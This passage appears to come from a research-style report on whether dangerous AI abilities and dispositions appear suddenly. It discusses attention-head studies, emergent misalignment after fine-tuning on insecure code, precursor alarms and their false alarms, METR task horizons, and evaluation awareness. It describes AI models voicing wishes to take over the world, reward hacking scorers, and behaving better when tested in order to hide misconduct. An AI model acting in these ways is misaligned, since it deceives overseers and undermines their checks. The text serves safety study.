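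To find out what had changed, Baherwani and colleagues examined the models' attention heads, the parts of a transformer that determine which earlier tokens each token draws on. They copied the attention patterns from the first checkpoint that had the skill into the checkpoint just before it, leaving the rest of the older model unchanged. Replacing the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. The older checkpoint therefore had nearly all the components it needed, but some of its heads did not yet attend to the right tokens. It resembles the model in the 50-step example that could reliably do 49 steps but not the last.

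This result is partly circular, because the researchers picked the 16 heads that raised the probability most on the same prompt. Their artificial tasks are better evidence, because they knew the correct attention pattern in advance. In one of these tasks, a model had to compute each output bit from three of 16 input bits. Its loss fell in sudden steps, each occurring when the model found the right inputs for one output bit. When the researchers biased attention towards the right inputs from the start, the plateaus disappeared and the model learned almost at once. In another task, making the input longer turned smooth learning into a long plateau followed by a drop in loss.

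Agents have to find relevant facts in long records of their own actions, so sudden gains of this kind could be common in agentic work, though nobody has shown that they are. The Pythia models all had fewer than a billion parameters, and the skills were basic.

Sudden gains in single skills are compatible with smooth progress overall. Michaud and colleagues propose that a language model learns a very large number of separate skills, each abruptly and at its own time, and that these small jumps add up to a smooth loss curve. The Pythia results fit this proposal. If dangerous agency consists of many skills of similar importance, it should also grow smoothly. But if a model already has all of those skills but one, as in Lermen's argument, it could learn the last one within a few hundred training steps.

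### When fine-tuned models become misaligned

The examples so far all concern capabilities, but another of Zhao and colleagues' experiments comes closer to a propensity. They trained 80 small models per setting to turn English statements into questions, using examples that fitted two different rules. The correct rule moves the main verb's auxiliary to the front, and the wrong one moves whichever auxiliary comes first. The rules give different results only on unusual sentences. For example, the wrong rule turns "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move" into "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?" When the training text contained mostly sentences that hint at the correct rule, most six-layer models followed it every time, but some followed the wrong rule every time. All of them would have looked equally good on the questions they trained on. A developer trying to predict what a model will do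 in unfamiliar circumstances faces the same difficulty.

The most closely studied change of disposition in language models is emergent misalignment. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further, on code with security flaws. In some answers to unrelated questions, the model then said it was willing to kill people and wanted to take over the world. "Emergent" here refers to the spread from a narrow task to general misconduct, and does not imply a jump with model size.

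Whether the spread is sudden is a separate question. In "Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment" (2025), Turner and colleagues reproduced the effect with an adapter, a small set of trainable numbers attached to an otherwise fixed model. *An Emergent Mirage* (Rao, Gong and colleagues, 2026) reports that Turner's team found a sharp transition between aligned and misaligned behaviour, along with a spike in the gradient (the correction that training applies at each step) and a sudden turn in the direction of the adapter's numbers. If these signals were reliable, a developer could watch for them during fine-tuning without questioning the model.

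These early internal signs may not be reliable. Rao and colleagues repeated the procedure on Qwen2.5-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, training it on risky financial advice. The model became misaligned, but they found no clear gradient spike except one near step 200 that they considered spurious. The adapter's turn, at about the same step, did not coincide with the change in behaviour. When they alternated between harmful and harmless advice, the signal rose and fell throughout, regardless of which way the behaviour was changing.

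The study also shows that a difference in the training data can make a change look sudden. Forty harmless examples seemed enough to undo the misalignment, and further harmful training could not bring it back, but the harmless answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the lengths were matched, harmful training could make the model misaligned again. Anyone who claims to have seen a sudden change in disposition needs to rule out this sort of difference.

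*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) reports the widest comparison of checkpoints. Schreiber and Goldstein fine-tuned 12 open models, from 4 billion to 671 billion parameters, on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code. Each model had two seeds and about eight checkpoints over roughly 40 steps. A separate model graded its completions of 240 sentences about subjects such as deception, violence and power. Only two models became significantly more misaligned than their secure-code counterparts on both seeds, and both had more than 200 billion parameters. Three others did so on only one seed, so a developer who ran a single seed could easily have reached the wrong conclusion about them.

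Misalignment usually appeared late, after the models had learned an average of 93% of the coding task across the seven affected runs. On one seed of DeepSeek-V3.1, the largest model, misalignment stayed close to zero until step 8, when the model had learned 93% of the task, and then grew sharply. The two Qwen3-235B runs differed only in their seed, but the last checkpoint before misalignment appeared was at step 24 in one and step 12 in the other.

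These dates depend on a statistical test. Schreiber and Goldstein looked for the last checkpoint at which the difference from the secure-code model was not significant. Even a slow decline becomes significant at some particular step, and it would do so earlier with more test sentences. The date of onset is therefore no evidence that the onset was sudden. The whole curve of misalignment scores, with more checkpoints around the point where it bends, would be better evidence.

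Fine-tuning on reckless medical advice had a different result. All 12 models became misaligned, on average after 39% of their progress on the task, and none was still clean at any checkpoint where it had learned at least 90% of the task. This is probably because bad medical advice is already close to the harms the test covers. When a disposition changes thus seems to depend heavily on how far the training material is from the behaviour measured.

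A monitor that flags any large change in a model's outputs would be a poor substitute for measuring the behaviour itself. Arnold and Lörch (2025) broke down the changes during such fine-tuning. In Schreiber and Goldstein's summary, alignment made up only about 3% of the total shift and deteriorated last, after changes in style and persona had peaked.

A model's internal activity may give a useful sign before fine-tuning starts. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded this activity as a model read the test questions, and used it to predict the model's alignment scores on those questions after fine-tuning. This would help a developer decide which questions to watch, but it doesn't give the training step at which trouble will start. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) still describes the cause of the broad spread of misalignment as an open question,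 so nobody can say whether the same signs would precede other changes in disposition.

These studies measure what models write in reply to short prompts. A model that writes about taking over the world has not pursued that goal over many steps, so the studies are better evidence of how quickly a disposition can change than of how dangerous the result would be.

### Precursors and false alarms

A precursor is a measurable change inside a model that comes before a change in its behaviour. The best case for using one as a warning comes from induction heads, which are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy whatever followed it. With them, a model that has read "Mrs Dalloway" once can complete "Mrs" correctly the next time. Induction heads depend on a simpler head that looks at the previous token and forms before they do.

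Earlier forecasts were coarser. Snell and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned models directly on a task that normally only larger models could do. According to Zhao and colleagues' summary, models of some sizes then acquired the skill earlier, which suggests that smaller models had the capacity but had seen too few examples. The later Qwen experiments also suggest this, since extra exam questions had much the same effect as a larger model. Fine-tuning on the task helps predict the model size at which a skill will appear. In 2025 Aoyama and Wilcox used settings such as batch size to predict when induction heads would form during training, but their formula gives the same prediction for all runs with the same settings.

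In *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, a single-author preprint, Howe (2026) tried to predict when a capability would emerge in each individual run. Howe trained tiny two-layer models on one consumer graphics card. Thirty of them differed only in their random seed, and they learned to copy repeated text at different points between steps 5,650 and 7,400. An alarm went off when a model's previous-token head passed a fixed strength. The alarms came in almost the same order as the models learned to copy, with a rank correlation of 0.977 (1 is a perfect match). The median alarm came 975 steps before the model learned to copy, a lead of about 15% of the training up to that point.

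Correlation alone would have been misleading. A simple rule based on the training loss had the same correlation of 0.977, but its median warning was 50 steps, so it was detecting the change as it happened. The 30 runs were also similar enough that guessing the midpoint, step 6,525, for every run would never have been wrong by more than 875 steps. Howe's method narrowed this margin to about 150 steps on either side, and that interval contained the true time in all 15 held-out runs.

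False alarms are harder to measure, because they require runs in which the model never learns the ability. Howe deliberately created such runs by training ten models on text without repetition, where copying would not help, and five with only one layer, which made induction heads impossible. None of these runs set off the alarm.

Howe then designed a language to defeat the alarm. In this "trap language", looking at the previous token helps to predict ordinary text, so training favors the precursor even in a model that can never learn to copy. The alarm went off in all ten blocked runs. If an alarm always sounds when the ability is not coming, its likelihood ratio is at most 1, so hearing it is not evidence that the ability is coming.

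The remedy was to require both the previous-token head and some early improvement in copying at the same checkpoint. This rule gave no false alarms in the ten blocked runs and put the ten successful ones in the right order, with a median warning of 1,900 steps. Ten blocked runs are not many, though. Even if the true false-alarm rate were 26%, there would be a 5% chance of seeing no false alarms in ten runs. Pooling all 33 of Howe's blocked runs lowers the upper limit on that rate from 26% to about 9%.

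Halving the learning rate (the size of each correction) more than doubled the time between alarm and event, so a fixed forecast of 975 steps would have failed. The ratio of alarm time to event time was steadier. Its median was 84% over 80 runs, and a forecast based on it was right in all five new runs at a learning rate that Howe had not used before. A developer who changes the training recipe would still have to recheck the calibration.

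Some outside evidence supports the order of events. Howe found that the previous-token head appeared before copying in three families of public models. One checkpoint of OLMo-2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, had the head but could not yet copy at all. But Howe examined only one run of each model, so this evidence cannot show whether the head predicts differences between seeds.

This is still far from an alarm for dangerous agency. Researchers understand induction heads unusually well, but for most abilities that worry people, they don't know of any precursor. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this the "interpretability gap" in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of neural networks, and warn that it may widen as models grow. A general alarm that didn't require such understanding would help, but Howe's attempt at one is discouraging.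 In separate experiments, a probe of this type seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning but then failed on fresh runs. It had largely been picking up the experimenter's own changes to the training.

This problem is likely to be common in real models as well. For instance, deceiving someone requires keeping track of what they know, but so does teaching them. An alarm based on that skill would go off for every model that tutors well. It would need a second sign closer to deception, which will often come later and leave less time to respond.

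### What a developer can do with one large run

Repeated runs become scarce well below the size of the largest models. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) used five fine-tuning seeds for each model of 7 to 20 billion parameters, but only one at 70 billion because of limited compute. A company that spends most of its computing budget on one training run will not repeat it to find out whether an ability appeared by luck, but it can still learn something from experiments that need less compute.

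Saving and testing more checkpoints from the same run is the comparison that takes the fewest resources. A tester can locate a jump by checking the middle of the run and then repeatedly checking the middle of whichever part contains the change. Baherwani and colleagues used this method, which takes about eight tests to search 154 checkpoints. It works only if an ability stays once it has appeared, and Howe found that one Pythia model partly lost its induction heads late in training. It is therefore safer to test evenly spaced checkpoints first and then search between them. Dense checkpoints show how quickly this model changed, but not whether another run would have changed at the same point or at all. Dispositions are harder to compare across checkpoints, because a model may get better at recognising tests as training goes on.

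Partial reinitialisation, the method used on Qwen, gives a rough idea of how much chance affects whether a model learns the skill. A developer randomises the last layers of a trained model, or restarts from a late checkpoint with the data in a different order, and trains many short branches. If each branch uses 1% of the full run's compute, twenty use a fifth. The spread of results shows how reliably a model learns the skill from that starting point. All the branches share the same early training, so they can't show differences that arise there, and a narrow spread may understate how much full runs would vary.

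Repetition is more practical for dispositions that arise in fine-tuning, because fine-tuning may take only a few dozen steps and the developer can repeat all of it with different seeds. Ruling out bad behaviour still takes many repeats. If five runs all turn out well, the chance that the next one turns out badly could still be as high as 45%, at 95% confidence.

A developer can estimate how the chance of success rises with size by training smaller sister models on the same data with the same recipe. If the amount of data grows in proportion to the model, a model a tenth of the size takes about a hundredth as much compute to train, so 20 of them take about a fifth as much as the main run. But 20 runs give only a rough estimate. If 4 out of 20 succeed at one size and 8 out of 20 at twice that size, the difference could easily be luck, so it would be unwise to extrapolate from it.

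Sister models can also miss the change. Below the minimum capacity for a skill, every run fails, and you can't tell from a hundred failures how close the threshold is. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, no model below 200 billion parameters became misaligned on both seeds after training on insecure code. A company that tested only models below that size would have had little warning about DeepSeek-V3.1. The trend can even go down before it goes up. On Zhao and colleagues' counting task, the success rate fell for a while as networks got wider, then recovered. Sister models are therefore more useful when they show a rising risk than when they show none.

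Negative controls are runs in which the ability or disposition should not appear, and without them nobody can know how often an alarm is false. They are simple to make for fine-tuning, as with Schreiber and Goldstein's secure-code models. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* pairs each harmful dataset with a harmless one that resembles it. For an ability that comes from the main training run, the developer has to remove the data that teaches it and train again, and at frontier scale this has to be done in sister models. At least some of the controls should be traps, in which the model has another reason to develop the precursor. Howe considers a library of such blocked runs the most useful thing large developers could take from the work. Building one is feasible for a narrow skill, such as finding one type of software flaw, but would be much harder for goal pursuit in general, because people pursue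 goals in almost everything a language model reads.

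## Reading the trend in task horizons

Few companies can repeat their largest training runs, but outside testers can give every finished system the same tasks and check whether a new one differs sharply from earlier ones. METR's task horizons are the best-known such record for AI agents. A new system far above the trend would be evidence that agency jumps, if the measurements are precise enough to tell a jump from noise.

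### How METR measures a horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues introduced the 50% horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It is how long humans take to do tasks that a system completes with a 50% success rate. A system with a two-hour horizon usually finishes the tasks it can do in much less than two hours.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the current procedure:

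1. METR assembles tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task stands alone, and a program can score the result.
2. Skilled professionals attempt the tasks against the clock. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which stops one very slow person from dominating the result.
3. The AI system attempts each task six times, with tools and a limit on time and computation.
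4. Software and human reviewers look for reward hacking, in which a system gets a pass from the scoring program without doing the task. METR rescores those runs.
5. METR fits a curve that relates success to task length, and reads off the length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

The curve has the form

logit p = a − b log₂(t)

The fitted curve is logit p = a − b log₂ t, where p is the probability of success on a task that takes a person t minutes and logit p is the log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)). The number a reflects the system's ability, and b is how much the log-odds fall each time the task length doubles. At 50% the log-odds are zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(a/b) minutes. At 80% they are about 1.39, so the 80% horizon is 2^((a − 1.39)/b) minutes. A system with b = 0.6 and a 50% horizon of two hours therefore has an 80% horizon of about 24 minutes, and its predicted chance of success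 on an eight-hour task is 23%.

The human times are the least reliable part of the trend. METR's testers know nothing about a task beyond its instructions, so a two-hour task is one that a new hire could do in two hours. Someone who already knew the code might need far less. METR's suite contains 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had usable human timings for only five of them, and the other times are estimates.

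### The series and its margins of error

In January 2026 METR enlarged its suite from 170 to 228 tasks and recalculated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows of the table come from that recalculation, so they predate METR's March correction to its fitting. The last row comes from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), by Ajeya Cotra of METR. The final column gives the width of each interval in doublings.

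| Model | Release | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Width in doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 min | 1.6 to 6.9 min | 2.1 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 min | 32 to 106 min | 1.7 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 min | 74 to 201 min | 1.4 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 min | 117 to 480 min | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 min | 170 to 729 min | 2.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h | 3.6 |

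If horizons double every four months, the interval for Claude Opus 4.6 covers nearly 15 months of progress. A system could be most of a year ahead of the trend without our being able to tell from the data. But comparisons between successive models are more precise than these intervals suggest, because the intervals allow for drawing an entirely new set of tasks, whereas METR gives successive models largely the same ones. If the suite happens to contain too many easy tasks, every model's estimated horizon rises.

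Estimates are less reliable at the top of the range, because a model that solves almost every task leaves few failures for fitting the curve. Cotra described the suite as nearly saturated by March 2026. When METR added Claude Mythos Preview in May, it posted a notice that readings above 16 hours are unreliable. A reading above that level can show that a model is strong, but not whether it is on the trend or far above it.

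The estimated growth rate depends on the start date of the trend line. METR estimates a doubling time of 196 days from 2019 onwards, 131 days from 2023 (95% interval 107 to 161) and 89 days from 2024. On the older task suite, the last two figures were 165 and 109 days, so changing the tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling times by about a fifth. The change also raised GPT-5's horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty.

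Progress seems to have sped up, but it is less clear that this is runaway self-improvement. Runaway self-improvement might look something like a hyperbola, a curve that goes to infinity at a finite date. On data up to March 2025, METR found that an exponential curve fitted much better than either a hyperbola or a straight line. The comparison is worth repeating with newer models.

METR published a new version of the plot on 20 November 2026 with Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues' *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report from MIT Technology Review, reports that METR added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones, and found that some capabilities were still improving exponentially. It also reports that the models were weaker at work that called for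 judgement. When METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of the results useful. That score is all-or-nothing, so it doesn't measure how close the models came.

### Cheating and missing models

Reward hacking can change a measured horizon by more than a factor of two, depending on how the tester counts it. Suppose that on 16-hour tasks a system honestly solves 40%, cheats on 20% and fails on 40%. Its success rate is 40% if the tester counts cheating as failure, 50% if the tester excludes those runs, and 60% if the tester counts them as successes, as the scoring program does. With b = 0.6, the 50% horizons are about 10, 16 and 26 hours. Two models' horizons are comparable only if the tester applied the same rule to both. Testers assessing danger should also report the rate of cheating separately, because getting round a scorer is a small example of acting against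 the operator's wishes.

Unreleased models can make steady progress look like a jump. METR plots public models by release date, but companies may hold a model back for months or never release it. If the horizon doubles every four months and a company releases nothing for a year, its next public model will have eight times the horizon of its last one.

The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* covers an 11-week METR investigation of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026. Scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), and METR attributed most of the acceleration to AI. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that the public models alone could fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with growth otherwise at the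 old pace. The unreleased models rule this out and show a steeper slope.

The two readings call for different responses because a single step suggests that ability can jump, while a steeper slope means that the same stages arrive closer together. If horizons kept pace with Anthropic's index, a four-month doubling time would shrink to about two months. But the index doesn't measure task horizons, and these figures come from one company.

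### Which errors bend the trend

An error that changes every task's estimated time by the same factor makes every horizon wrong but doesn't affect the trend. If people need twice as long as METR estimates for every task, all the horizons double, and the line on a logarithmic chart moves up without changing its slope.

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested the trend by carrying the uncertainty in how long tasks take people through to the final results. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons changed much more. Accounting for people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the usual difference between two people would multiply or divide them by 2.3. An error of that size, equivalent to about five months of progress, matters when judging whether a model has reached a danger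 level set in hours, but not when looking for a break in the trend.

The measured slope could be biased if METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest testers. The long tasks would then look shorter than they are, and the estimated horizons of the best models would be too low. ErnestScribbler could not check this without more data from METR.

A deeper problem is that equal multiples of human time may not be equal steps in difficulty for an AI system. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. In place of log₂(t) they put a flexible curve that can only rise or stay level, and let the data determine its shape:

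logit p = a − b f(log₂ t)

The curve f, which converts human time into difficulty for AI, was close to a straight line over most of the range but nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Their models predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR's type of curve did, mainly for systems with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest systems, the curves nearly coincide.

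This changes the trend less than one might expect. Nguyen and Fithian's model also estimates each system's ability directly, as the number a. After rescaling, those estimates match METR's published horizons almost perfectly (R² = 0.996). METR fits a straight line through the flat stretch, so its horizons behave like ability scores expressed in minutes. The steady climb on the chart therefore reflects a steady climb in ability, but the exact task length it gives for a GPT-4-era system is doubtful.

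The flat stretch is also a small, real example of gradual progress producing a sudden change. Because tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI on average, a modest gain in ability made a wide range of them feasible at about the same time. Nguyen and Fithian warn that another flat or steep stretch could lie beyond the longest existing tasks, which take about 30 hours. A straight-line fit would not detect it. If work that takes a person a week is barely harder for an AI system than work that takes two days, horizons could jump without any unusual progress in ability.

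### From rare success to near-certainty

The fitted curve can also show how long AI systems take to go from almost never completing a task to almost always completing it. During this period, people could notice a dangerous ability developing.

Suppose a system's 50% horizon is five times its 80% horizon. From the formulas above, b = 1.39 / log₂(5), or about 0.6. Going from a 10% to a 90% chance of success raises the log-odds by 4.39, and each doubling of the horizon adds b, so the rise takes 4.39/0.6, or about 7.4 doublings. That is about 29 months if the horizon doubles every four months, and a little under two years if it doubles every 89 days.

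Suppose a harmful plan needs ten such tasks to succeed in a row, and their outcomes are independent. Each task then needs a success rate of 79% for the plan to have a 10% chance of success, and 99% for a 90% chance. The plan's rise from 10% to 90% starts later than a single task's, once the horizon is nearly five times the length of each task. It is also faster, but still takes about 5.4 doublings, or 21 months.

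Some recent models have a wider gap between the two horizons, which, taken at face value, makes the transition look slower. METR's first figures for Claude Opus 4.6, in February 2026, were 14.5 hours at 50% and 63 minutes at 80%, a ratio of nearly 14. This gives a slope b of about 0.37. With that slope, success on the single task takes 12 doublings, or four years, to rise from 10% to 90%, and success on the chain of ten takes nearly nine doublings, or about three years. The ratio may not be accurate, because the model was near the ceiling of the task suite and METR had not yet corrected its fit.

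That is not reassuring, because the curve describes the average over tasks of the same length rather than individual tasks. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, for example, METR found that GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If GPT-5 had a 50% chance of success on each of those tasks, six runs of the same task would all have had the same result only about 3% of the time.

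Across all the systems, Nguyen and Fithian found that 83% of the sets of repeated runs were unanimous, meaning all successes or all failures. If runs were independent and task length determined the odds, about 60% should have been. Most of the uncertainty about whether a system will complete a task of a given length comes from not knowing which task it is.

By a rough calculation, the 29-month climb in the average success rate is compatible with eight-month climbs on single tasks. Suppose that tasks that take humans equally long typically differ in difficulty for AI by a factor of seven in either direction, and that success on each task rises from 10% to 90% in only two doublings. The average over many tasks would still take about 7.4 doublings to make the same climb, because different tasks improve at different times. Just under 30% of the tasks near a system's horizon would give mixed results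 in six runs, which is close to the third that METR found for GPT-5.

Even the eight-month figure depends on the assumption that the same tasks are hard for successive systems. Nguyen and Fithian's results suggest that this is only partly true, because repeated runs of a system on the same task gave the same result more often than the system's ability and the task's difficulty could explain. Each system has its own strengths and weaknesses, so a new one may succeed every time on a task that its predecessor always failed, even if the average trend is smooth.

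### The trend outside METR's tasks

Task horizons have also grown exponentially and rapidly in other kinds of work. In *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler*, Holmes and Schmitt (2026) applied METR's curve to 50 problems from a website that combines mathematics with programming. The best systems had 50% horizons of about 2.5 to 4.3 hours, and the frontier horizon had doubled about every 75 days. The human times came from the five fastest solvers of each problem, so an ordinary strong solver would have needed longer.

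They also tried a simpler curve, in which a system has a constant chance of making a fatal mistake in each minute of work. The success rate then falls exponentially with task length, and the 50% horizon is always 3.1 times the 80% horizon. This curve fitted moderately well. If it were right, the success rate on a single task would rise from 10% to 90% in about 4.5 doublings of the horizon, or 18 months. METR's curve can produce ratios of 5 or more, which are larger than a constant error rate allows. This again suggests a mixture of tasks that are easy for a system and tasks that are hard for it.

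Agents perform much worse on work inside AI companies. The November 2026 edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often agents complete real research tasks on their own. From March to October, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The rate varied greatly with the kind of work, and was 79% for monitoring training runs but only 25% for writing code for the software that serves models to users.

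In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam uses such data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it are badly misleading about real work. He puts the 80% horizon at about nine minutes inside Google and 16 minutes inside OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figures for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. METR's chart shows four hours at 80% for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam also says that OpenAI's internal horizon grew far more slowly between June and October than the forecasts predicted.

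He is right about the level, but the estimated speed depends on which success rate is used. A curve fitted to OpenAI's two pairs of figures, taking three and six hours as rough midpoints, puts the 50% horizon at a little under an hour in March and a little over two hours in October, which means it doubled about every five months, not far from METR's pace. The 80% horizon hardly moved, from about 13 minutes to 17. These estimates are crude because the curve is fitted to only two points, and the 80% horizons are extrapolated well below two hours, where OpenAI's figures begin. Researchers may also have given the agents harder work as they improved. Still, the calculation suggests that agents came to complete more of the long tasks without becoming much more dependable on the short ones.

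METR expects horizons at higher reliability to follow a similar trend to the 50% and 80% horizons, because those two have moved together on its own tasks. OpenAI's data are a reason to check this before relying on it. Horizons at higher reliability matter most for harms that a single mistake would expose.

### A possible break: answering without written reasoning

One series does seem to have departed from its trend: the task horizons of systems that have to answer immediately. These systems can't first write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought (CoT), as recent systems usually do.

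The *Think Fast* paper collected such measurements from 2019 to April 2026. Its median forecast was that horizons without written reasoning could exceed seven minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. In September 2026, *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* reported results for OpenAI's new model on tasks from the same collection. It put the 50% horizon between eight minutes and an hour, probably between 15 and 40 minutes. The UK's AI Security Institute separately estimated a horizon of 30 minutes on mathematics alone. If those figures are right, the series was more than three years ahead of the forecast, which would be a discontinuity of several years by AI Impacts' definition.

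The weakness is that GPT-6 Astra had nearly run out of test. It got at least 98% of the answers right on 10 of the 37 benchmarks. On the 31 with short answers, the best-fitting curve gave a horizon of 2.5 hours, but the interval ran from 13 minutes to no upper limit. To obtain a usable figure, the post added imaginary benchmarks made up of longer tasks and assumed that Astra would fail all of them. The estimate depends heavily on how many there are and how long their tasks would take:

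| Imaginary benchmarks added | Median horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 h | 13 min to no upper limit |
| One, of 32-hour tasks | 1.6 h | 11 min to 219 h |
| Three, of 4, 8 and 16 hours | 43 min | 10 min to 5.1 h |
| Ten, from 2 to 96 hours | 23 min | 8 min to 1 h |
| Twenty, starting at 1 hour | 13 min | 6 to 28 min |

It is reasonable to assume that Astra would fail a 32-hour task without writing anything down. Assuming total failure at two hours is a stronger claim, because it nearly rules out a two-hour horizon before the fitting starts. A reader of the post raised a similar objection, and the reply conceded that the approach was not very principled. The range in the fourth row is narrow mainly because of the two-hour assumption.

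The starting point is just as uncertain. GPT-5.5, the OpenAI model that *Think Fast* had tested, had an estimated horizon of three minutes, with an interval from 50 seconds to 62 minutes. That interval contains Astra's entire probable range. If GPT-5.5's horizon was really 15 minutes, Astra's may be only twice as long.

Another comparison in the post shows no jump. Sixteen of the 37 benchmarks each gave a usable horizon for Astra. The post puts the median of these horizons at two to three minutes (its table gives about four), close to GPT-5.5's three minutes overall. This comparison probably understates the change, because it leaves out the benchmarks that Astra had saturated, some of which showed its largest gains.

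The plain scores are better evidence because they compare two models on the same questions and don't depend on a fitted curve. Astra did at least as well as GPT-5.5 on 33 of the 37 benchmarks, with a median gain of 12 percentage points. The gains varied widely. The score rose from 1% to 55% on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles, and from 44% to 100% on a test of causal reasoning. It rose only from 25% to 31% on sudoku and from 14% to 24% on crosswords.

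This pattern is strong evidence of a large improvement on some tasks. It is weaker evidence of a break in the overall trend, since the size of the break depends on GPT-5.5's uncertain starting point and on tasks that don't exist. Longer benchmarks would settle much of the question, especially if testers also ran them on GPT-5.5 and any models in between. Either way, the tests use short-answer questions, so they measure one ingredient of capability and don't involve pursuing a goal over many steps.

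### What a smooth trend says about dangerous agency

A run of new models on METR's trend is evidence against very large jumps in the ability to do well-defined technical work. A model with ten times the horizon the trend predicts would probably have stood out, at least below the 16-hour ceiling, but one with twice the predicted horizon would not. The evidence is also limited to the kind of work METR tests. METR found similar exponential trends in other domains but at very different levels, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A system could have a horizon of ten hours for programming and ten minutes for persuading a suspicious administrator, and a jump in persuasion would not show up on a chart of programming horizons.

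Horizon tests do not measure propensity or opportunity. The tester supplies the goal and the tools, so a system that would never pursue a harmful goal gets the same score as an equally able one that would. Two models could still both fit the trend even if one was willing to act against its operators and the other was not.

The trend also doesn't show how risk rises with capability. Gregory Lewis, in *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis* (2026), argues that we can usually use benchmark scores to rank systems, but not to measure how much better one is than another. For some achievements, such as a scientific breakthrough, and for some harms, any success rate above zero is transformative. Going from 0% to 2% on a catastrophic task could matter more than going from 40% to 80%, but the first change would barely show on a chart of 50% horizons.

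As Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026) point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, expected harm can also grow while every rate of misbehaviour stays flat. A misbehaviour rate can't exceed 100%, but the damage from each case has no such limit. Suppose a system misbehaves in 1% of its long tasks every year, and the damage it can do is proportional to its horizon. If the horizon doubles every four months, expected harm grows eightfold a year. This would be gradual onset, but it would leave much less time to respond than the flat rate suggests.

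Individual task results are more informative here than the horizon. To find out whether a particular danger is arriving, a tester should choose the tasks it depends on and report the results for each one separately for every new model. Six runs per task are too few, since it takes about 30 to be fairly sure of seeing at least one success when the model succeeds one time in ten. If the success rate on several of these tasks goes from zero to 100% between one model and the next, that is evidence of a jump in capability, even if the average horizon is exactly where the trend predicted.

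## Testing situational awareness, and what it does to other tests

Task horizons can't show whether a system would act against its operators. Researchers can put the system in a situation where it could and watch what it does, but this fails if the system behaves better because it is being watched. They therefore test *situational awareness*, a system's knowledge of what it is and of its circumstances. They focus mostly on one part of this, *evaluation awareness*, which is the system's ability to recognise a test.

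### Why awareness could come early

Yudkowsky's thought experiment involved a system that behaves well only until it is sure that nobody can catch it. To time its misconduct this way, a system has to know that it is an AI, that people test AIs, and which of its prompts are tests. Situational awareness should therefore come before strategic concealment, which makes it a candidate precursor.

*The Reasoning Trap* (2026) describes five levels of situational awareness. A system first recognises that it is an AI, then tells testing from deployment, then understands its training, then reasons about how its answers will affect its own future, and then predicts its own behaviour. The paper places the critical danger in the top two levels, and says current models have firmly reached the first and are only beginning to reach the second. This is a threshold view of the risk, but a list of levels can't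 show whether models move through them gradually or all at once.

Situational awareness has the same weakness as a warning sign as the alarm in Howe's trap language, because it can also develop for other reasons. For example, an assistant that knows it is an AI without a web browser gives better answers about what it can do. *Safety by Measurement* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) points out that situational awareness and deception can each look manageable alone but create a different kind of risk together. A low awareness score is more informative than a high one, because a model that can't recognise tests can't deliberately behave better in them. Its behaviour in tests may still differ unintentionally from its behaviour in use, because real requests differ from test questions.

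### What the tests ask of a model

Laine and colleagues published the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD) in 2024. According to *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025), SAD tests whether a model knows facts about itself, can pick out text it wrote, and can follow instructions that require knowing what it is. In an example from *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), the model should answer in German if it is an AI and in English if it isn't. Many later studies use SAD's "stages oversight" section, which has 200 prompts from tests and 200 from ordinary use.

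Needham and colleagues (2025) used transcript classification. They showed models transcripts of earlier conversations and tasks and asked whether each came from a test or from real use. This measures whether a model can tell the difference when asked, but not whether it would consider the question unprompted.

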